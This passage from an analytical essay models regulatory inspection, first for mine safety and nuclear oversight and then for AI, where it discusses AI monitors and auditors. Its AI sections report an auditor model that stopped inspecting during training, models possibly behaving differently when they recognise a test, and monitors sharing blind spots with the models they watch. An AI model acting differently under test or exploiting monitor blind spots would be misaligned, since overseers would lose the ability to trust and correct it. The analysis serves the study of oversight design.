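American mine safety shows how an enforcer can run out of capacity. After Congress raised penalties in 2006, mine operators contested far more of them. At the House Committee on Education and Labor's February 2010 hearing, *Reducing the Growing Backlog of Contested Mine Safety Cases* (2010), chairman George Miller said that the share of fines under appeal had risen from one third to two thirds. The backlog had grown from 2,100 cases to 16,000. Miller said that 48 mines would probably have faced tougher sanctions without the backlog.

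Heavier penalties can therefore backfire by giving companies more reason to fight each case. In the example with ten developers and two investigations, doubling the penalty would double the tipping point if nothing else changed. If each case also took three times as much work, the tipping point would fall from 5 to 3.3.

*In 32 Years MSHA Has Never Successfully Exercised Its Pattern of Violations* (2010), an audit by the Department of Labor's Office of Inspector General, shows swamping even more clearly. The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) has the power to take special action against mines with a "pattern of violations". Ten coal mines met the criteria for a warning but didn't receive one, because managers worried about resources had capped the number of mines that could be warned in each district or field office. A mine's risk of a warning therefore depended partly on how many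 others in its area also qualified.

There is much less evidence that the shortage led to more violations. Mine deaths fell from 76 in 2006 to 35 in 2009, while the backlog grew. The agency reported that eight of the ten mines later reduced their rate of serious violations. At the hearing, the senior Republican present pointed out that operators had to correct hazards even while contesting a citation, and blamed changes in agency policy for the appeals.

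In April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine killed 29 miners. Miller said the mine was one of the 48, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mines' use of appeals slows safety enforcement, lawmaker says*. The agency found that a computer error had left the mine off its latest warning list, so the backlog may not have been decisive.

The agency then reformed its procedures, and the number of mines it flagged for further review fell from 51 in 2010 to 12 in a later screening, according to West Virginia Public Broadcasting's *Number of repeat mine safety violators down*. By 2015 it flagged one of about 13,600 mines. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Recent Pattern of Violations reforms by MSHA led to significant improvements* reports that the agency had put only seven mines on the list since the reforms. This fits Kleiman's argument that a credible threat against a few offenders can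 reduce violations with little punishment. But the Associated Press's *APNewsBreak* reports that the mining industry credited its own safety programme. Mines with unusually bad records would also tend to improve somewhat anyway.

The American nuclear industry is closer to an example of inspectors losing interest. In 2025, 90 of the country's 95 reactors were in the highest performance category, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. In March 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approved changes that, together with other measures, cut baseline inspection hours by 38%. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* lists improved performance among the reasons, along with better technology, a statute and an executive order. The commission also dropped five inspection procedures under which inspectors had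 found little, and moved the most important parts into other procedures, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026).

This is a reduction in inspection after years of few problems, but far from a collapse. Fewer inspections may be sensible if they still deter violations, but it is too early to know whether they do.

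### Which problem fits AI

An enforcer could run out of capacity even with only about eight frontier developers, because each investigation is large. If an office can complete only one a year, the tipping point with the payoffs above is 2.5 violators, so three are enough to make violation worthwhile. A single lawsuit can cover many incidents at one company, which means fewer but larger cases. Developers can also make cases larger by contesting them, as mine operators did.

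The funding problem in the tax model is less relevant to AI developers. Attorneys general and the European AI Office rely on public budgets, which don't shrink when a developer breaks a safety rule. The problem would apply if developers' fees paid for monitoring and a developer could stop paying when it stopped complying. If fines funded the monitors instead, their budget would grow with the number of violations, which would help against swamping but have the same drawback as a bounty.

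Which of the two failures is more likely probably depends on the duty. If victims report violations, investigation is the bottleneck, and a low starting violation rate offers protection. If monitors have to search for violations, as with skipped safety tests, a low starting rate may discourage them from searching.

### Data that would tell them apart

The numbers of routine checks and credible leads, and the share of those leads that the enforcer fully investigates, would be better evidence than the number of penalties.

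If monitors are losing interest, routine checks should decline after a quiet period even though staff are available. If they have too many cases, staff should be fully occupied while the backlog grows and the share of leads they investigate falls. Temporarily adding staff would be a stronger test. If violations stay low after the extra staff leave, swamping was probably the problem.

These figures should include checks that found nothing. Lukyanov (2025), in *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap*, shows that compliance can also fail because a company comes to doubt that its inspector can carry out audits. In the model, every period without an audit increases this doubt. After enough such periods, the company violates even if the inspector is trying as hard as possible.

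For example, suppose a developer believes there is a 20% chance that its monitor is badly understaffed. An understaffed monitor audits in 10% of quarters, and a well-staffed one that tries its hardest audits in 50%. The developer initially expects an audit with probability 42%, just above the running example's inspection threshold of 40%. This probability falls to 38% after one quarter without an audit and to 21% after four. A single clean audit would then raise it to 36%. If an enforcer published only its penalties, that audit would not appear in the record, and an outside researcher could mistake the developer's doubts about the monitor's capacity for the monitor's loss of interest.

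## AI agents as violators and inspectors

So far, the violators have been companies and the monitors have been agencies or outside assessors. AI agents can enter the inspection game by doing a developer's compliance work, by breaking rules themselves, as in the attack on Hugging Face, or by inspecting.

### Agents that do compliance work

In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) expect AI agents to take over much of the computer-based work that safety rules require, such as attacking a model to find its flaws, running safety tests, writing transparency reports and corresponding with regulators. Automation would help less where a rule calls for physical security, human testers or a fixed waiting period.

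The developer is still the player, because it decides whether to run these agents. If they make compliance cheaper, its gain from a violation, g, falls because it saves less by not complying. As with any fall in g, this lowers the inspection threshold but not the deterrence threshold. The gain would stay high for any rule that imposes a delay, since no agent can shorten a six-month waiting period.

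Violations can also spread through compliance tools, without copying. If all eight developers buy the same tool and it misreads a rule, the violation rate goes from 0% to 100% at once. This is another reason to have several competing vendors, which O'Keefe and Frazier want mainly to keep prices down. They also suggest that regulators might inspect users of approved tools less often, except for firms that gave their tools misleading information. But a regulator that rarely inspects a firm may not find out that it did this.

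### Language models as developers and regulators

For AI agents whose own conduct is under inspection, one question is whether they respond to payoffs as the model assumes. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, had two language models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, play a game between a developer, a regulator and a user. The same model took all three roles in any one game. The payoffs follow Alalawi and colleagues:

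- The user gets 4 from adopting safe AI, and either 0.8 or −0.4 from adopting unsafe AI.
- The developer gets 4 if the user adopts its product. Safety work costs 0.5, and a strict regulator fines an unsafe developer 1.5.
- The regulator gets 4 if the user adopts. Being strict costs 0.5 or 5. Catching an unsafe developer costs another 0.5 and brings a reward, whose size varied between games.

Once the user has adopted the AI system, the developer and the regulator play an inspection game. The developer gains 0.5 from a violation and faces a penalty of 1.5, so it does better by violating unless the regulator is strict at least a third of the time. If being strict lowers the regulator's payoff by 5, its reward for catching a violation must exceed 5.5 before enforcement can be worthwhile.

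In single-round games of this kind, the evolutionary model usually predicts that users adopt AI, developers are unsafe and regulators are lenient. GPT-4o tended to reject AI in the user's role, and in the regulator's role it became stricter as the reward rose. Some of these choices made no sense given the payoffs. When even unsafe AI was worth 0.8, adopting it was better for the user whatever the others did, yet GPT-4o still tended to reject it when enforcement was expensive. Buscemi and colleagues hypothesize that GPT-4o mixes the payoffs with attitudes from its training data.

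In a second version, users adopt only if the regulator has a reputation for strictness. GPT-4o leaned towards adoption, safe development and strict regulation whether the cost of enforcement was low or high, while theory predicts this only when the cost is low. Mistral Large leaned towards rejection, unsafe development and leniency at both cost levels, which theory predicts only when the cost is high.

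Over ten rounds, GPT-4o's play came closer to the predictions. Its developers and regulators started out cooperative and became less so, whereas Mistral Large's cooperation fell at first and then recovered. One result that fits the inspection game well is that GPT-4o's regulators, when rewarded for catching unsafe developers, were strict more often in settings where more developers were unsafe.

*Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) added a fourth player, a commentator who can give up some payoff to investigate either the developer or the regulator. The same two language models played single rounds. When commentators investigated developers, developers were mostly safe and regulators were always lenient, as theory predicts. But leniency was an easy choice, because in the paper's sample prompt it gives the regulator a higher payoff in all eight combinations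 of the other players' choices. When commentators investigated regulators, regulators were still mostly lenient and developers were less safe than the evolutionary model predicts.

Neither paper's main text reports how many runs these frequencies are based on, so the smaller differences are hard to judge. Both studies used software from *FAIRGAME* (2025), which found that results in another game varied with both the model and the language of the prompt.

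None of these games tests the rare-strategy result, because each has only one developer and one regulator. No player can copy a peer with a higher payoff, and a frequency of 30% means 30% of the runs, not 30% of a population. The same is true of tests that use the inspection game itself. *M3-BENCH* (2026) includes a one-shot version with a gain of 4, a fine of 6 and an inspection cost of 1, and *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) had models play an employee for 150 rounds against an algorithm playing the employer. Models can also act differently when they recognise a test, so the violation rate measured in tests may be lower than the x0 in real use.

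### Training a solver and an auditor together

Agarwal and colleagues studied two models that learn from the game. A solver answers a question, and an auditor decides whether to challenge the answer. Let k be the cost of an audit, r the reward for catching a bad answer and w the auditor's penalty for challenging a good one. In their equilibrium, the share of good answers is (r − k)/(r + w), so the share of bad ones is

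x\* = (k + w) / (r + w)

This is the deterrence threshold with a penalty for false alarms. In the running example, a penalty of 1 for each false alarm raises the threshold from 25% to 40%. The equilibrium audit rate, which is g/p in another notation, is the solver's extra gain from a bad answer divided by the difference between its reward for a good answer and its reward for a bad answer that the auditor catches.

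A designer can put this equilibrium anywhere by choosing the rewards, but training may never settle there. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the equilibrium is generally not a stable attractor, and cite earlier work in which learning cycles rather than converging. The best outcome for the designer is instead a solver that gives good answers and an auditor that rarely has to act, but this isn't an equilibrium because the solver could then gain from bad answers. Agarwal and colleagues therefore keep changing the rewards during training to hold the two models near this outcome.

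The experiment used two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small coding model. One copy, the solver, wrote a program or declined the task. The other, the auditor, wrote a test meant to expose a bug or declined. A controller chose one of eight reward tables, trained the solver for 75 steps and then the auditor for 75, and scored the result on separate problems. It repeated this 80 times, favouring tables that had scored well but continuing to try the others. A correct program scored 1, a wrong one that the auditor caught scored 0.5, and a wrong one that the auditor missed scored −1.

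| Training method | Wrong programs, as a share of all samples |
|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% |
| Solver trained alone | 62.2% |
| Both trained, simple fixed rewards | 60.8% |
| Both trained, default fixed rewards | 59.8% |
| Both trained, changing rewards | 28.6% |

Agarwal and colleagues report a 52% reduction in coding hallucinations, from 59.8% to 28.6%, based on a single training run per method. None of the three alternatives switched rewards at random, and the controller's final estimates for the eight tables were nearly equal, so the benefit may have come from varying the rewards more than from choosing them well.

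Much of the improvement came from declining tasks, which isn't always a good sign. A solver trained alone with a small reward for declining was wrong in only 1% of samples, but it declined 97.5% of the time. The solver trained with changing rewards was more selective about what it declined. When forced to answer everything, it failed on 86% of the tasks it would have declined, compared with 58% of all tasks. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, it was wrong 57% of the time, compared with 84% for the solver trained with simple fixed rewards, but it solved fewer problems.

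### An auditor that stopped auditing

The run with default fixed rewards is the closest thing to a collapse of inspection in a trained AI system. Just over halfway through training, the auditor declined to test 99.7% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues explain that the auditor had too little incentive to inspect once correct programs became common.

This resembles the rare-strategy result, except that wrong programs still made up about 60% of the samples on the separate problems at the end of training. The auditor's threshold may have been very high. The default table gave it 1 for a catch, −0.15 for a test that missed a bug, −1 for a false alarm and 0.05 for declining to test a correct program. Assume that its tests exposed a quarter of the wrong programs and wrongly failed a fifth of the correct ones. Testing a wrong program would then earn 0.25 − 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.14 more than declining,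 and testing a correct one would earn 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25 less. Testing would be the better choice only if more than about 65% of programs were wrong.

Another of the eight tables raises the reward for a catch to 1.7, lowers the penalty for a false alarm to 0.55, and penalizes the auditor for declining to test a wrong program. With the same two error rates, the threshold falls to about 44%. A controller that switches between the tables changes the threshold, so there is no fixed k/r to compare with the starting violation rate.

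This remedy requires larger rewards as violations become rarer, because auditing is worthwhile only while r exceeds k/x. With an audit cost of 1, r must exceed 20 when 5% of answers are bad and 1,000 when 0.1% are. Agarwal and colleagues propose a protocol that avoids having to adjust the reward to the violation rate. An external judge reviews every answer that the auditor flags and a random share of the rest, so the auditor can lose reward for a bad answer it let through, much as in Bova, Di Stefano and Han's pay for vigilance. If the auditor never flagged anything, a random share of 10% would not deter the solver in the running example, but it would reveal that the auditor had stopped working.

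All this requires a designer who controls both sides' rewards. A company that trains its own agents and monitoring models has that control, but a regulator has no such control over a developer.

### Why training is not imitation

In Ishikawa and Fontanari's model, an inspector changes strategy after noticing that a colleague did better. Training an AI model instead compares several responses from the same model. In Agarwal and colleagues' method, the auditor produces eight responses to the same program, and training makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely. The AI model can end up inspecting with any probability, whereas an inspector in the imitation model always inspects or never does. The company sets the AI model's revision rate through its training schedule.

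The difference shows in the equations. Suppose that a single adjustable number θ sets the auditor's probability of inspecting, y = 1/(1 + e^−θ). Its expected reward is y(xr − k). The slope of this reward with respect to θ is y(1 − y)(xr − k), and if training moves θ in proportion to the slope, y changes in proportion to

y²(1 − y)²(xr − k)

The equation for this simple form of training has y²(1 − y)² where the replicator equation, which describes imitation, has y(1 − y). Training in this form never eliminates inspection completely, since y can't reach exactly zero. But once inspection is rare, it recovers much more slowly than under imitation, by a factor of about 100 at y = 1%.

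This factor doesn't apply exactly to the experiment's method, which rescales rewards, but a similar problem arises. If the auditor declines 99.7% of the time, all eight responses to a program are the same about 98% of the time. They then earn the same reward, so the auditor learns nothing from them. The premise that an unused strategy never returns is therefore nearly true of such an auditor, even though it learns in a completely different way. A designer can fix this by forcing some tests during training or by restarting from an earlier version.

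If nobody notices that an auditor model has stopped inspecting, the habit survives training. The auditor from the failed run also almost never wrote a test on the LiveCodeBench problems. After a company stops training a model and deploys it, the model will not learn to inspect again just because violations rise.

### A thousand copies of one model

Counting AI agents individually overstates the population size N if the agents are instances of one model. For example, a company might run 1,000 such agents and ten monitoring models, for a nominal population of 1,000 and a population ratio of 0.01.

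Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, measured how often two agents fail together across 18,000 missions in which one agent handed its work to another. When both were instances of the same model, both failed on 90% of the missions on which either failed. Using a different model for the second agent reduced this overlap significantly, but choosing one from another company did not reduce it further.

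*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) uses a single number for such overlap, the correlation ρ between any two agents' errors. If ρ is the same for every pair, the share of n agents that fail varies by chance as much as it would with

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent agents. For 1,000 agents, a correlation of 0.01 leaves an effective population of about 91, and a correlation of 0.1 leaves about 10. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured 0.92 for two instances of one model, which would leave 1.1. Their agents failed at tasks and did not set out to break rules, so the figure for violations could be different. Agents with different instructions, tools and users would also be less alike.

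Still, the base model can matter a lot. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) had groups of identical models play a game about contributing to a common pool, with no manager and no communication. Claude models cooperated 100% of the time, DeepSeek models 64%, Grok models 16% and Qwen models 0%. In a population of agents built on one model, the starting violation rate may depend mostly on which model it is.

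Using several models helps less than their number suggests. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) compared programs that coding agents had written for the same task. Among pairs of programs whose failures could be compared, 55% of those from different agents failed on exactly the same cases, against 65% of those from the same agent. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers or model families may overstate how diverse a system is. Communication can also make agents more alike. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), agents lost more diversity when they exchanged opinions in groups than they did alone. A million agents built on eight base models might therefore behave like eight players or fewer.

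The most important consequence for the inspection game is that one update can change every copy of a model. The rare-strategy result depends on violation spreading from agent to agent while inspection collapses. But if a training update teaches a model a harmful shortcut, the violation rate can go from 0% to 100% overnight, past any threshold, without any agent copying another. A low violation rate before the update would therefore not predict the rate after it.

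Copies also make inspection easier. If each of 1,000 agents violates on 5% of its tasks, independently of the others, a random sample of 60 task logs has a 95% chance of including a violation. Catching one violation can lead to a correction that reaches all 1,000 agents. But the agents may all violate on the same unusual kind of task, which a small sample could miss.

Copies of the same model make poor additional monitors because they may miss the same violations. Suppose each of three monitoring models misses 40% of violations. If their errors are independent, all three miss the same violation only 6.4% of the time. If they instead share a single outcome with probability 0.9, as copies might, and are otherwise independent, this rises to 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 6.4%, or about 37%, which is only slightly better than one monitor's 40%.

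### Cheap inspection and expensive false alarms

AI inspectors affect the deterrence threshold most directly, because they lower k. Agarwal and colleagues' method still worked when they replaced the auditor with a model less than half its size. But a check that takes little compute can still create a lot of work for people.

Suppose an agency monitors AI agents by reading a log of each task. A person takes an hour to read a log, costs $50 an hour and never misses a violation. A confirmed violation is worth $200 to the agency. The threshold is 50/200, or 25%, as in the running example.

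Now let an AI system scan every log for $0.10, so that people read only the logs it flags. It flags 80% of the logs that contain a violation and 2% of those that don't. If a share x of the logs contains a violation, the agency earns on average

0.8x(200 − 50) − 0.02(1 − x)50 − 0.10 = 121x − 1.10

dollars per log. Inspection is worthwhile when x is above 1.10/121, or 0.9%. A starting violation rate of 10% is below the threshold with human readers and far above it with the scanner. In the limit of very few inspectors, the model's prediction would change from violation taking over to violation dying out.

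Of the $1.10, a full dollar pays for people to read false alarms. Even if scanning were free, the threshold would fall only to 0.8%. Fewer false alarms would help much more:

| Clean logs that the scanner flags | Deterrence threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 0.08% |
| 1% | 0.5% |
| 2% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 4.1% |

O'Keefe and Frazier's sample statute would require an automated evaluator to have a false-positive rate of at most 1%, a figure they give only as an illustration. A 1% rate would cause little trouble for an agency that evaluates eight models, but it would produce about 1,000 false alarms in 100,000 clean logs.

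Violations by AI agents could be serious even at rates far below the 0.9% threshold. If one log in 1,000 contains a violation, the scanner finds 80 of the 100 violations in 100,000 logs but also flags 1,998 clean logs. Reading all the flagged logs takes one person about a year of full-time work, so reviewers could become the bottleneck, as in Jin, Sokol and Wagman's model. The agency would spend $113,900 on catches worth $16,000, so if it cared only about catches, it would switch the scanner off. If each catch were worth $2,000 instead of $200, the threshold would fall to 0.07% and scanning would be worthwhile again.

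Shared blind spots can undo much of the saving. If the scanner is a copy of the model it monitors and flags only 10% of violations, the threshold rises from 0.9% to 6.9%. The agency might not notice, because few flags could mean either that the scanner misses most violations or that the agents rarely commit any. To check, it could have people read a random sample of unflagged logs. Reading one in 1,000 would add about five cents per log and raise the original threshold only from 0.91% to 0.95%. If 5% of all logs contained violations and the scanner missed nine in ten, a sample of 100 unflagged logs would include, on average, between four and five with violations.
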